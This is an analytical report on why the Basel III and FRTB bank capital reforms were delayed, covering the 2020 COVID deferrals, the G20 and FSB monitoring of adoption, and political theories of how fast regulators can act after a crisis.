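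The US agencies proposed their version of the final Basel III package in July 2023, four months after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a lender with about $200 billion in assets. The proposal would have covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, including many regional lenders with little trading business. The agencies estimated that it would raise the common equity requirements of the affected banking groups by 16%. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a softer version that would raise requirements for the largest banks by 9%. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives both estimates.

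Neither version became law. On 19 March 2026, the agencies, under new leadership, withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank. The new proposals reach well beyond trading. *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* (Wolak, 2026) reports complaints about them, including one about a 250% risk weight for the right to collect payments on other lenders' mortgages. At that weight and an 8% capital requirement, a bank needs $2 million of capital for every $10 million of such rights.

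The overall effect on capital changed more strikingly. The 2023 proposal would have raised requirements substantially, but Koyluoglu (2026), in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, expected the new rules to reduce the burden on banks.

Capital requirements for trading would still go up. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents banks and other firms that trade derivatives, collected estimates from the eight largest and most interconnected US banks for *US Basel III Endgame* (2026). Market-risk capital would rise by about 89% if these banks used the standard formulas for everything, and by about 30% if they used models wherever they currently have approval. The standard formulas therefore require about 45% more capital than a mix of formulas and models, which explains why banks care so much about the conditions for using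 models.

ISDA was asking for lower requirements when it published these figures. They cover only market risk, so a bank's total requirement could still fall. For example, if a bank has a total requirement of $100 billion, including $10 billion for market risk, a 30% increase in the market risk requirement adds $3 billion. If the new rules also cut the requirement for its loans and other risks by $5 billion, the total falls to $98 billion.

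These proposals fit the idea of a reform window. The first came soon after a bank failure and would have raised capital requirements by 16%, and each later version required less capital. But control of the White House and leadership of the agencies changed between the second and third versions, which could explain the last reduction even if public attention had not faded.

The March proposal also had no application date. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) raises the concern that risk managers will struggle to get money and staff for a project with no deadline. The G20 summits had given standard-setters deadlines for their drafts, but the people who had to build the systems had none. The banking and housing groups asked the agencies not to apply the rules before 2028, more than 19 years after Lehman failed.

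Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed's board to vote on the final rule before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). American banks remain under the market-risk rule that took effect in January 2013 until the agencies' final rule takes effect.

### How one delay leads to another

In 2009 Geithner expected countries that agreed on higher standards to hold one another to them. A country that applies a strict rule wants its rivals to apply it too. But a country can also protect its banks by waiting for its rivals to apply the rule first, which is easier and needs nobody else's cooperation.

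The large jurisdictions mostly waited to apply the FRTB. The EU postponed it in 2024, citing uncertainty about the American rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, moved its date to 2027 and gave the same reason. The European Commission postponed again that June. *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain was reviewing the American and European proposals before settling its rules for internal models. Two months later the Commission justified its relief measures partly by citing delays and departures from the standard in Britain and the United States.

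The American delay had more to do with a domestic dispute over how much capital banks should hold. The delay stopped the others because American banks do so much of the world's trading business.

The argument about competition has some merit in this market. Suppose a European bank and an American one each run a desk that needs €100 million of capital and has to earn 10% on it. If the European requirement alone rises to €140 million, the European desk must earn €14 million a year instead of €10 million. Its customers are large firms that compare prices, so it may lose them to the American bank if it charges more. A local bank lending to small businesses is less likely to lose customers to a foreign competitor with a lower requirement.

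Despite the same argument, the EU had applied the 2009 revisions by the end of 2011, a year before the United States did. At that time the financial crisis was recent, a sovereign debt crisis was under way in Europe, and G20 leaders had personally promised the reforms. Canada and Japan later applied the FRTB without waiting for the United States. So competition made delay attractive, but governments could still choose to go ahead.

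Delay can also make the rules more expensive to follow, as the Commission's account of risks with few prices shows. Banks could meet the price test more easily if specialist companies pooled transaction data from many banks, but those companies have little reason to invest while hardly any banks use the new models. Without pooled data, more risks fall under the heavier charge, so the models save less capital and fewer banks consider them worth building. Each jurisdiction that adopts the rules late reduces the number of customers for pooled data and gives banks elsewhere a stronger argument for relief.

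Concessions spread in a similar way. Other jurisdictions had already decided to use the profit-and-loss test only for monitoring, so the Commission did the same. It aimed to match both the differences it had found elsewhere and those it considered "extremely likely", which meant the EU was prepared to relax a rule because it expected another jurisdiction to do so. Other authorities study European rules before finishing their own, so relaxing a rule on that expectation could make them more likely to relax theirs.

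Waiting had some value, because the Committee corrected faults in the 2016 text before most banks had to use it. If European trading desks fail a test for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models, supervisors would want to know before the failures affect capital requirements. However, the later European postponements rested mainly on what other jurisdictions had or had not done, and a country can give that reason for as long as any important rival is late.

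### Who monitors adoption, and what the review found

The Basel Committee tracks the adoption of its standards through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, and the FSB collects the results for the wider G20 programme. Under a framework that G20 leaders endorsed in 2011, the FSB monitors priority areas more closely and reports on them in more detail.

By 2025 the G20 doubted that this was enough. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency that year, asked the FSB to review fifteen years of monitoring. Randal Quarles led the review with a small group that included the head of the BIS and the president of BaFin. The FSB presented him as an external chair, but its *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* page notes that he had once led the FSB. His term there ended in 2021, and for most of it he was also the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The American agencies did not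 propose the final Basel III package while he held that post.

His interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), nevertheless described "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Basel III remained incomplete, with a timeline "now nearing two decades", and several members worried that the delays and the differences between national versions had themselves become a source of risk.

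Other reforms from the same period had gone further:

| Reform | State of adoption in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Largely complete; the gaps were in countries with a small share of trading |
| Pay in financial firms | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Winding up large banks without public money | Significant progress, but gaps in legal powers and funding |
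| Money market funds and other investment funds | Uneven |
| Basel III | Incomplete |

Competition alone cannot explain why Basel III was adopted more slowly than the derivatives reforms, because banks compete across borders in derivatives too. The derivatives reforms mainly required firms to report their trades and to pass standard contracts through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them fails. They did not depend on years of argument over models and risk weights. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the two sets of rules also differ in cost and in the authorities that apply them.

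The interim report concluded that adoption was incomplete despite an active monitoring programme, and added, "We should ask ourselves why." Quarles deliberately left the causes for later. The report also excluded any advice to the Basel Committee on how to write or monitor its standards, so the most delayed reform was partly outside the review.

The FSB wrote that it "fully respects" each jurisdiction's freedom to decide when and how to apply what it has agreed to, but it works on the assumption that members will implement recommendations they all supported. Peer pressure has less effect when several of the most important members are late at the same time, because each can cite the others' delays.

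In March 2026 the FSB's chair wrote in the foreword to its annual report that the review had "revealed a slowdown in implementation" and that the next phase would look for the root causes. FSB (2026) also made better monitoring a priority. The second report followed later that year and, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20* page, covers how policy development can improve the way countries apply policy. This focus shifts some attention from the countries that apply a standard late to the bodies that write it.

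Andrew Bailey, the chair who reported the slowdown, is also governor of the Bank of England, which had postponed the FRTB. Officials who agree on international standards also have to answer at home for their banks' competitiveness, and by 2025 that had become the more pressing duty.

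## The COVID deferrals of 2020

On 27 March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, GHOS delayed the application of the finished FRTB and the rest of the final Basel III package by a year. This was the first postponement of the finished FRTB, made by the governors who had approved it.

Banks came under real pressure in early 2020 as the main American share index fell by 30% between February and March, companies drew heavily on their credit lines, and investors withdrew cash from some money market funds. But the banks had not caused this crisis. GHOS, which had responded to the 2008 crisis by agreeing on new requirements in 2009 and 2010, responded to this one by postponing requirements.

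### What the governors moved

The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) postponed three sets of rules from 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2023: the standards completed in December 2017, the FRTB, and new rules on what banks must publish about their risks. It also postponed full application of the output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models, from 2027 to 2028.

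GHOS said banks and supervisors needed "operational capacity", meaning staff, systems and management time, to deal with the pandemic. It did not expect the delay to weaken banks, because the postponed standards added to capital rules already in force. Its members unanimously repeated that they expected full implementation by the new dates.

A week later the Basel Committee (2020) also postponed a revised method for deciding which banks are so important globally that they need extra capital. With IOSCO, it delayed the last two phases of margin rules for derivatives traded without a clearing house. These rules make each firm in a contract set aside collateral in case it fails to pay. They already applied to the largest traders, and these phases would bring in smaller ones. In their joint announcement, the Basel Committee (2020) and IOSCO cited displaced staff and volatile markets.

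| Standard | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Final Basel III package, FRTB and disclosure rules | January 2022 | January 2023 |
| Output floor at its full level | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Revised method for globally important banks | 2021 | 2022 |
| Margin rules for firms with over €50 billion of these derivatives | September 2020 | September 2021 |
| Margin rules for firms with over €8 billion | September 2021 | September 2022 |

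In 2019, before the pandemic, the Basel Committee and IOSCO had already postponed the last phase of the margin requirements from September 2020 to September 2021.

### Loan losses and the principles for relief

The Committee also changed how expected loan losses counted against capital. Accounting standards introduced after the 2008 crisis require a bank to record a loss when it expects one, instead of waiting until the borrower is about to default. But in a sudden slump, banks' expected losses all jump at once, and each dollar a bank sets aside for them reduces its capital.

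The Basel Committee's *Measures to reflect the impact of Covid-19* (2020) let countries soften this effect. In 2020 and 2021, banks could add back to their common equity up to 100% of the extra provisions caused by the new accounting approach. The relief would then shrink in equal steps over three years. If a bank's extra provisions stayed at $400 million, it could add back the full amount for two years and then, for example, $300 million, $200 million and $100 million. Banks still had to report the losses in their accounts and publish their capital ratios with and without the relief.

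Under the same guidance, a bank could use the government's risk weight for a business loan that the government had guaranteed in full. If that weight was 0% instead of 100%, the capital requirement for a $100 million loan fell from $8 million to nothing. Banks could also exclude payment holidays when working out whether a borrower was more than 90 days late, the usual threshold for default.

The Financial Stability Board's *COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), published on 15 April, set out five principles for such measures. Authorities would share information, use the flexibility in existing standards, and look for ways to reduce the burden on firms, including by delaying deadlines. They would also keep to common international standards and "not roll back regulatory reforms", and they would coordinate the end of the temporary measures. The Basel Committee had announced its main deferrals by then,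 so the principles mostly set limits on what countries might do next.

### Postponing a rule, releasing a buffer, weakening a requirement

Postponing a future rule did not change how much capital a bank needed in 2020. Releasing a buffer and weakening a rule already in force both lowered that amount, but of the two, Basel III provides only for releasing a buffer.

The countercyclical buffer is the clearest example of a buffer designed to be released. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold 7% common equity plus a 1% countercyclical buffer, or $8 billion. If the authorities cut the buffer to zero, the same $8 billion can support about $114 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the bank can make about $14 billion more in ordinary business loans.

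Few countries had much to release. According to the Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021), only eight of its 27 member jurisdictions had such a buffer or had announced one. Six of them released it completely, one reduced it and one left it unchanged. About half of the authorities in one of the Committee's surveys thought the buffer had been too low before the pandemic.

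The conservation buffer works differently, because a bank may draw on it without any decision by the authorities but must then retain part of its profits. If a supervisor halves the buffer to 1.25%, the full requirement falls from 7% to 5.75%, and a bank with common equity of 6% no longer has to retain those profits. Cutting the buffer therefore removes a safeguard meant to apply in a crisis.

Brazil halved the buffer but told banks to show that they could have paid any dividend under the old buffer too, and later restricted payouts across the banking system. Indonesia exempted certain banks from the buffer entirely. In *Reflections on regulatory responses to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), BIS officials Borio and Restoy identified another borderline case, the extra requirements that supervisors often set for individual banks. Some of these work like a buffer for bad times, but others cover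 risks that the general minimum misses, and a bank that uses up the second kind may be close to failing.

The leverage ratio also gave banks a reason not to buy government bonds when customers rushed to sell them for cash in March 2020, because it treats safe assets the same as risky ones. The US agencies temporarily excluded Treasury bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve from the calculation.

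| Measure | Effect | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the final Basel III package and FRTB | Postponed a future rule | January 2023 |
| Delay of the last margin phases | Postponed a future rule | September 2021 and 2022 |
| Countercyclical buffer cut to zero | Released a buffer | No fixed date |
| Provisions added back to capital | Weakened a rule in force | Phase-out over three years from 2022 |
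| Conservation buffer halved in Brazil | Weakened a rule in force | March 2021, with a year to rebuild |
| Certain Indonesian banks exempt from the conservation buffer | Weakened a rule in force | March 2022 |
| Treasury bonds left out of the US leverage ratio | Weakened a rule in force | March 2021 |

The American exemption for bank holding companies ended on schedule. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), a November report to G20 leaders, found that most of its members' measures used flexibility already in the framework and that the others were temporary, usually with a stated duration. However, the Committee was generous about what counted as flexibility. It included a cut from 75% to 70% in an older floor on modelled requirements, the same kind of limit as the output floor it had just postponed.

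Some of the relief corrected a fault in the 2009 market-risk revisions. As prices swung in early 2020, banks' VaR rose and losses exceeded the models' estimates more often, which can increase the multiplier. Some banks switched their stress period to the most recent 12 months, which produced the double counting that critics of the formula had complained about. Several supervisors ignored some of these losses when they set multipliers, and some let banks exclude the latest 12 months when choosing a stress period.

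The deferral of the FRTB kept this formula in use longer, but it made no difference in the spring of 2020 because the FRTB would not have applied before 2022.

### Whether banks used their buffers

Supervisors repeatedly told banks that they could draw on their buffers. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision commit to ongoing coordinated approach* (2020) called a "measured drawdown" of buffers appropriate until the crisis was over and promised banks enough time to rebuild them afterwards.

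Of the 232 banks covered in the Committee's 2021 report, only two were inside their capital buffers at any point between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020. One had been there before the pandemic, and the other was out again within a quarter. The median bank's common equity ratio fell by just 0.14 percentage points.

Banks' behavior in 2020 is weak evidence about what they would do in a worse crisis, because most of them never came close to using their buffers. They had entered the year with far more capital than in 2007. Governments then supported their borrowers, and many supervisors limited dividends, which kept capital in the banks. The Basel Committee could not separate the effect of its reforms from the effect of public support.

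Banks with less capital above their requirements and buffers lent less during the pandemic than banks with more. This held in most of the tests that also controlled for their overall capital level. In the euro area, each additional percentage point of this headroom was associated with about 2.5% more new lending. Banks seemed to want to keep their capital well above the top of the buffer.

Banks had several reasons not to use their buffers. No bank wanted to be the first and look weaker than its rivals. Investors might lose interest payments on some of the bank's debt. The bank also had to consider how soon it would have to rebuild its buffer. Fitch, a rating agency, typically expected this within two years, whatever supervisors promised. When the Committee surveyed its members, supervisors either saw no effect from their assurances or could not tell.

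This behaviour offers a better argument for the deferral than the one GHOS made. Although a requirement due in 2022 ties up no capital in 2020, if banks insist on a margin above their requirements, some may start building up capital well before a higher one takes effect, and lend less in the meantime. The Committee did not test whether the deferral helped in this way.

### Operational capacity or cover for delay

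There is good evidence that staff time was short. The teams that would have had to build the FRTB systems were also managing trading losses from home in March 2020. The Risk.net article *EU banks seek FRTB delay, citing 'strain' of virus* reported that European banks wanted relief from the new reporting rules for this reason. Supervisors were stretched too. The Basel Committee postponed its remaining 2020 checks on whether members' rules matched the standards and skipped an impact study for the first half of the year.

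Banks were also asking for a lot. The European Banking Federation's *EBF letter calls for European measures to face COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) went to the EU institutions on 11 March, the day of the World Health Organization's announcement. According to Agence Europe's *COVID-19, industry is calling for a delay*, 21 financial organisations asked on 26 March for more time for the margin rules, and they got it eight days later. Swissinfo's *Banks lobby regulators to relax post-crisis rules* describes a globally coordinated campaign that extended to accounting and climate change, which suggests that some banks were using the crisis to press complaints they already had.

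Lobbyists also wanted to change the rules themselves. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) argued that the EU should study the effects of the pandemic and then tailor the final Basel III reforms to support the recovery. But GHOS changed only the dates in its March decision, and in November it declared the post-crisis Basel III agenda closed, apart from limited adjustments. American Banker's *EU bank watchdogs warn on industry plans to soften regulations* reported that 25 European central banks and supervisors wrote to the European Commission in 2021 to oppose a weaker version of the reforms.

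The strongest evidence against operational capacity as a full explanation is how little most countries had done before the deferral. Of the 19 jurisdictions in the Committee's November 2020 report, which counts the EU as one, 15 had not published even a draft rule for the output floor, little more than a year before the original deadline. The pandemic may have held up some of these drafts, but many members had been late with older standards too. The net stable funding ratio had been due in January 2018, and in 2020 only 12 of the Committee's 27 members had final rules for it in force. Countries that were already behind would probably have missed the original deadline, and the deferral gave them one they could still meet.

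Members were also selective about what they put off. Several had the staff to apply parts of the postponed package early, including a rule that made lending to small and medium-sized firms cheaper. The new standard formula gives many of these loans a risk weight of 85% instead of 100%, so a bank needs $6.8 million of capital for $100 million of them instead of $8 million.

If a shortage of staff had been the main obstacle, members should have met the new date once staff were available again. By November 2020 one member had already moved the FRTB to 2024. HM Treasury and the Prudential Regulation Authority had welcomed the March decision and promised a timetable consistent with the one-year delay, but Britain, the EU and the United States all missed the new date.

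These later delays had their own causes, such as the American dispute over capital and Europe's reluctance to move first, so they are not evidence that GHOS acted in bad faith. A one-year pause was a reasonable response to the conditions of March 2020, though it also suited governments and banks that were in no hurry. The shortage of staff explains only a small part of the delay that followed.

### Why a deferral is easier to agree

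GHOS could decide in 16 days because it had little to negotiate. A new capital requirement needs a definition, a formula and a number, and the members must work out what each would cost their banks. Deferring an existing one only required them to choose a new date. The revised margin standard of April 2020 changed nothing else of substance.

A new requirement and a delay also hurt different people. A new requirement immediately costs identifiable banks money, and they will complain to their supervisors and finance ministries. A delay saves those banks money but makes it somewhat more likely that a bank will fail during the extra year, and the depositors and taxpayers who would bear the loss do not know who they are. Among the members that decided on the delay, it mainly hurt those that had prepared on time. South Korea had already published a final rule for the output floor, and Russia had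 one in force. Neither had to wait for the others, so a member that disliked the delay had less reason to block it than a member has to block a requirement it does not want.

Most countries could also carry out the deferral of the final Basel III package by doing nothing, since they had no domestic rule to amend. The margin rules, by contrast, were already in force in 19 of the Committee's member jurisdictions, and the law firm Sidley (2020) pointed out that regulators would have to change their own rules before the delay took effect.

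The last margin phase began in the United States, the EU and Britain on its new date, September 2022, because that date was in their rules and would apply unless someone changed it again. The output floor's new date, January 2023, was mainly in the Committee's timetable, so it had no effect wherever legislators or regulators had not yet acted.

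## How much faster the work went, and why

After Lehman failed, GHOS took two years to agree on the main numbers of Basel III, but in 2020 it took 16 days to postpone the final package. Whether two years was fast depends on how long such agreements took before the crisis, and on whether members later lost the time they had saved.

### Four intervals

Most of the dates used for the table below come from the Basel Committee's history. For the standards of 2009 and later, the "failure" is Lehman's collapse. For Basel I, it is Mexico's announcement in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, which started the Latin American debt crisis and made supervisors worry about how little capital the large banks had. For the 2020 deferral, the interval begins when the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic.

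| Standard or decision | Failure to agreement | First draft to final text | Final text to planned application | Planned to actual application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | About 6 years | 7 months | 4 years 5 months | No delay reported |
| 1996 market-risk amendment | No single failure | Almost 3 years | 2 years | None in the US |
| Basel II | No single failure | 5 years | 2½ years; 3½ for the most advanced models | Little in the EU; over 6 years for advanced models in the US |
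| 2009 market-risk revisions | 10 months | 21 months; 6 for stressed VaR | About 1½ years | 1 year in the EU, 2 in the US |
| Basel III | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years for the first requirements, 8 for the last | 1 year in the EU and US |
| FRTB, 2016 text | 7 years 4 months | 3 years 8 months | Almost 4 years | Replaced before it applied |
| FRTB, 2019 text | 10 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months | 3 years | 5 years in the EU; not yet in force in the US |
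| 2020 deferral | 16 days | No public draft | Immediate | None |

Basel III went from draft to final text five times as fast as Basel II. Basel I was faster still, even without pressure from a summit. The United States and Britain had announced a joint proposal in January 1987, so the hardest bargaining came before the Committee published its own draft that December. The 1996 amendment took longer partly because the Committee changed its mind. *Landmark development*, a Risk.net essay, describes how, in April 1995, the Committee departed from its 1993 proposal and accepted banks' own models.

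Basel III was planned to take nine years from draft to full application, compared with five for Basel I and eight and a half for Basel II, so the crisis did not shorten the process as a whole. Some parts did move faster. The first Basel III requirements were due three years after the draft, and in July 2009 the Basel Committee told banks and supervisors to start following its new guidance on risk management immediately. But the capital rules required new systems and domestic legislation, and phasing them in used up the time saved in drafting.

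The final interval has also grown. The EU will be seven years late in applying the 2016 trading-book text, which was first planned to take effect at the end of 2019. The Basel Committee (2025) found that at the end of September 2025, the new credit risk rules were in effect in about 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, but the new market risk rules were in effect in fewer than 40%. That was almost three years after the start date GHOS had set in 2020.

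Much of the 80% is recent, as the final standards came into effect in more than 40% of the members during the preceding twelve months. Most of that increase came from the EU, which accounts for eight of the 27 members and started applying the standards on 1 January 2025. GHOS has stopped naming a deadline. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that GHOS expects the remaining members to finish "as soon as possible".

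### Where the clock starts

Starting the clock at Lehman's bankruptcy makes the 2009 and 2010 agreements look faster than they do from most other starting points:

| Start of the clock | To the 2009 market-risk revisions | To the main Basel III numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reach the interbank markets, August 2007 | 23 months | 37 months |
| Financial Stability Forum's recommendations, April 2008 | 15 months | 29 months |
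| Lehman fails, September 2008 | 10 months | 24 months |
| Last full public draft, January or December 2009 | 6 months | 9 months |

The comparison with Basel II also depends on the starting date. The Committee counts almost six years of preparation before the 2004 text, including work before the first draft. A similar count for Basel III might run for 40 months, from August 2007 to the December 2010 text. By that count, Basel III took a little over half as long as Basel II, but only a fifth as long if both are measured from draft to final text.

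The end date is just as hard to establish. In 2010 the Committee postponed several hard subjects, and its own history dates the end of the post-crisis reforms to 2017. That was eight years after the first Basel III draft, whereas Basel II took only five years from draft to final text. The 2009 revisions to the trading rules also dealt with what the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) calls "the most pressing deficiencies" and left the structural flaws for the FRTB. Part of the speed-up therefore came from officials finishing what they could finish quickly and moving the rest into a separate project with its own name and dates.

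The acceleration was still real. Six months for stressed VaR and one year for the Basel III text are short compared with the two preceding negotiations, and supervisors did not know in August 2007 that they would need a new definition of capital. Lehman's failure is a sensible starting point for measuring how fast officials can move once their governments demand a result, but a poor one for estimating how long the work takes from the beginning.

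### Theories of the reform window

Political scientists have several explanations for why reforms come in bursts. One is Thomas Birkland's idea that a burst can start with a focusing event, a sudden, uncommon and harmful shock that the public hears of at about the same time as the officials responsible. The officials then can't handle the problem quietly, and people who had long asked for change get a hearing. Lehman's bankruptcy fits the description much better than the losses of 2007, which built up over months and which few people outside finance could follow.

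Birkland found that the effect of a disaster depends partly on whether experts have organised themselves and have proposals to push. In the United States, earthquakes did more than hurricanes to improve preparation for the next disaster, because scientists and engineers had done this for earthquakes. After hurricanes, politicians mostly argued about relief money.

John Kingdon gave the proposals an even larger role. In his account, problems, proposals and political moods usually develop separately. A policy window opens when officials recognise a problem while the mood favours action, and someone has to attach a workable proposal to the problem before the window closes. The proposal may be older than the problem and have little to do with it. For example, the G20's Washington plan covered tax secrecy. Tax havens did not cause the crisis, but several governments already wanted to act against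 them.

Neither theory explains why a country would want an international rule when it could pass its own. In David Singer's account, a national regulator can get into trouble with the legislature for being too lax if banks fail, or too strict if they lose business to foreign rivals. In calm times, some level of domestic regulation usually avoids both problems. When confidence in the banks is falling and foreign competitors face looser rules, there may be no such level, so the regulator tries to get the competitors' rules tightened as well.

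Singer tested this on Basel I. After the Latin American debt crisis, Congress told American regulators to strengthen bank capital, and American banks complained that Japanese rivals could operate with much less. The regulators responded with a common minimum. Singer's second case was the 1988–1992 talks among securities regulators on capital for securities firms. They ended without an agreement even though IOSCO provided a place to negotiate.

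By the same reasoning, the opportunity for reform should end once people trust the banks again, because complaints about competitiveness then carry more weight than fears of failure. A column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) describes something close to this. All members of the Basel Committee had just called for full application of Basel III, but behind that "façade of unity" some regulators thought the rules promised only the "stability of the graveyard". One of the column's examples of the changing mood is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, who had led the Financial Stability Forum's reform programme in 2008.

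### The fund runs of March 2020

In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of the total, from American money market funds that lend to banks and companies and sell their shares to institutions. These funds had the same weakness that brought down the Reserve Primary fund in 2008. Investors can take their cash out the same day, but the fund cannot always sell its assets that fast, so whoever leaves first does best. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend banks the money to buy the funds' assets, and the run subsided.

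The Financial Stability Board published draft proposals in June 2021 and the final version that October, 19 months after the run. This was faster than Basel III on the first interval in the table and much faster on the second. But the Board let each member choose the measures that suited its market. Members could make departing investors pay the cost of selling assets, require funds to hold something like capital, or restrict what the funds could own.

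Responses varied by jurisdiction. In July 2023 the American securities regulator raised the share of assets that a fund must be able to turn into cash within a day from 10% to 25%, and within a week from 30% to 50%. That same month the European Commission completed a review of its own fund rules and proposed no changes. In October 2025 the Board's implementation review still described adoption as uneven.

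### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and two other American regional banks, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months. Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, had to accept a takeover by UBS on 19 March. Together the four banks had more than $1 trillion in assets. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute, the training arm of the BIS, calls the episode the most significant banking stress since the crisis that began in 2007.

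These failures raised questions about the 2010 rules. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew about a quarter of its deposits in a single day, and outflows across the failed banks far exceeded those assumed in the liquidity ratios. Credit Suisse consistently reported a net stable funding ratio above the required 100% before it collapsed.

Another question concerned bonds that banks say they will hold until repayment. Suppose a bank pays $100 million for a ten-year bond with 1.5% interest, and market rates then rise to 4.5%. The bond is now worth about $76 million, but the bank can keep it in its accounts at $100 million, so its capital ratio does not change. If depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell the bond, it must record the loss of about $24 million all at once.

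On 5 October 2023, the Basel Committee published a report on the causes and lessons of that year's banking turmoil (Regulation Tomorrow, *Basel Committee report on the 2023 banking turmoil*, 2023). By comparison, the G20 had set up the Financial Stability Board within seven months of Lehman's collapse. In 2023 the Board reviewed how its 2011 standard for winding up large banks had worked, as JD Supra describes. The Basel Committee (2024) then sent finance ministers a progress report on liquidity risk at the request of Brazil's G20 presidency. In March 2026 the FSI still listed policy options that the Committee was exploring "over the medium term".

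Work on the rules began only this year, with a review of guidance. In May the Basel Committee (2026) agreed to consider whether its September 2008 principles for managing liquidity risk needed updating. On 18 November, 44 months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it agreed to consult the public on targeted revisions, according to AiSeek's *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026), an automated news summary. By contrast, the Committee published two liquidity ratios, a leverage ratio and a new definition of capital within 27 months of Lehman's failure.

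The countries where the banks failed went further at home and then met resistance. Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* concludes that industry opposition effectively killed the July 2023 US capital proposal in its original form. In June 2025, the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital, which needed parliament's approval.

American liquidity policy has since changed direction. After 2023, supervisors wanted banks to be ready to borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending against collateral. *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reports new supervisory principles that instead support borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. In October, *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026)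 described a coming revision that would include the window in the liquidity coverage ratio. One expected benefit is that banks could lend more, though few people were asking for that in March 2023.

The muted response can be explained without a theory of windows. Most of the failed banks were not subject to Basel III, because the United States had exempted banks of their size from much of it. The FSI also notes that supervisors had spotted the problems but acted too late and too gently. If the fault lay in supervision and national exemptions, a new international standard was not the obvious remedy.

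### Which causes survive

Officials and scholars have offered at least six reasons for the speed of 2009 and 2010. Setting them against the slower cases gives a rough test:

| Proposed cause | Basel II | 2009 revisions and Basel III | FRTB | Fund runs, 2020 | Bank failures, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shared by the main powers | No | Largely | Fading | Yes, for weeks | Partly |
| Drafts in hand | No | For some parts | Partly | Yes | Partly |
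| Existing venue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders' deadlines | No | Yes | Few | No | No |
| No ratification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened industry | No | Yes, at first | No | Partly | No |
| Result | Standard after 5 years of drafts | Standards 10 and 27 months after Lehman | Standard, then a second version | Options for members | Reviews and a planned consultation |

The Basel Committee wrote both Basel II and Basel III, so the existing venue cannot explain why Basel III went faster, though it may still have been necessary. Walter's *The political economy of post crisis regulatory response* describes the regulatory response to the banking crises of the early 1930s as "entirely unilateral and uncoordinated". Central bankers could already meet at the BIS, which had opened in 1930, but bank supervisors had no committee of their own. Chatham House, a British policy institute,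 gives a more recent example in its comparison of several crises. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and very little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. The damage was also far smaller than in 2008, so the lack of a venue was not the only difference.

Much the same is true of ratification, which none of the cases in the table required, whether fast or slow. The IMF's reforms, which did need national approval, suggest that avoiding ratification helps, but treaties are not always slow. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September governments had adopted two conventions, on giving early notice of accidents and on helping one another afterwards. These required little of countries that had not had an accident. Governments did not adopt a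 convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. So an agreement's content may affect its speed more than its legal form does. The informal route also has a drawback, which appears in the last column of the table of intervals.

Existing drafts explain much of the speed of the July 2009 trading rules, parts of which were four years old. They explain less of the speed of Basel III, because nobody had drafted the common definition of capital when Lehman failed. Having a text ready also doesn't guarantee a result. IOSCO's 2012 recommendations on money market funds didn't guarantee one, and neither did the agreed international text that the American agencies had to work from in 2023.

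Chatham House puts the condition of shared harm first, arguing that all major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit at the same time in 2008, which gave them the same incentives. This overstates how alike they were. Canadian, Australian and Chinese banks did not collapse, and those countries suffered mainly through trade and frightened markets. Germany and the United States both rescued banks and then disagreed about the leverage ratio. Their common interest was in reaching some agreement. Shared harm may be needed for a fast agreement, but it is clearly not enough. COVID-19 harmed every large economy more evenly than the financial crisis had, yet Chatham House itself concludes that the pandemic produced little lasting international machinery.

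Two of the causes, leaders' attention and the industry's weakness, vary with how fast the work went. Heads of government were waiting for Basel III in Seoul. The FRTB mainly had the Committee's own target of 2011, which it missed by four years, although the work was also harder. But attention speeds up whatever the leaders want, which may be a delay. The G20 leaders held an emergency video summit on 26 March 2020, and GHOS postponed its standards the next day.

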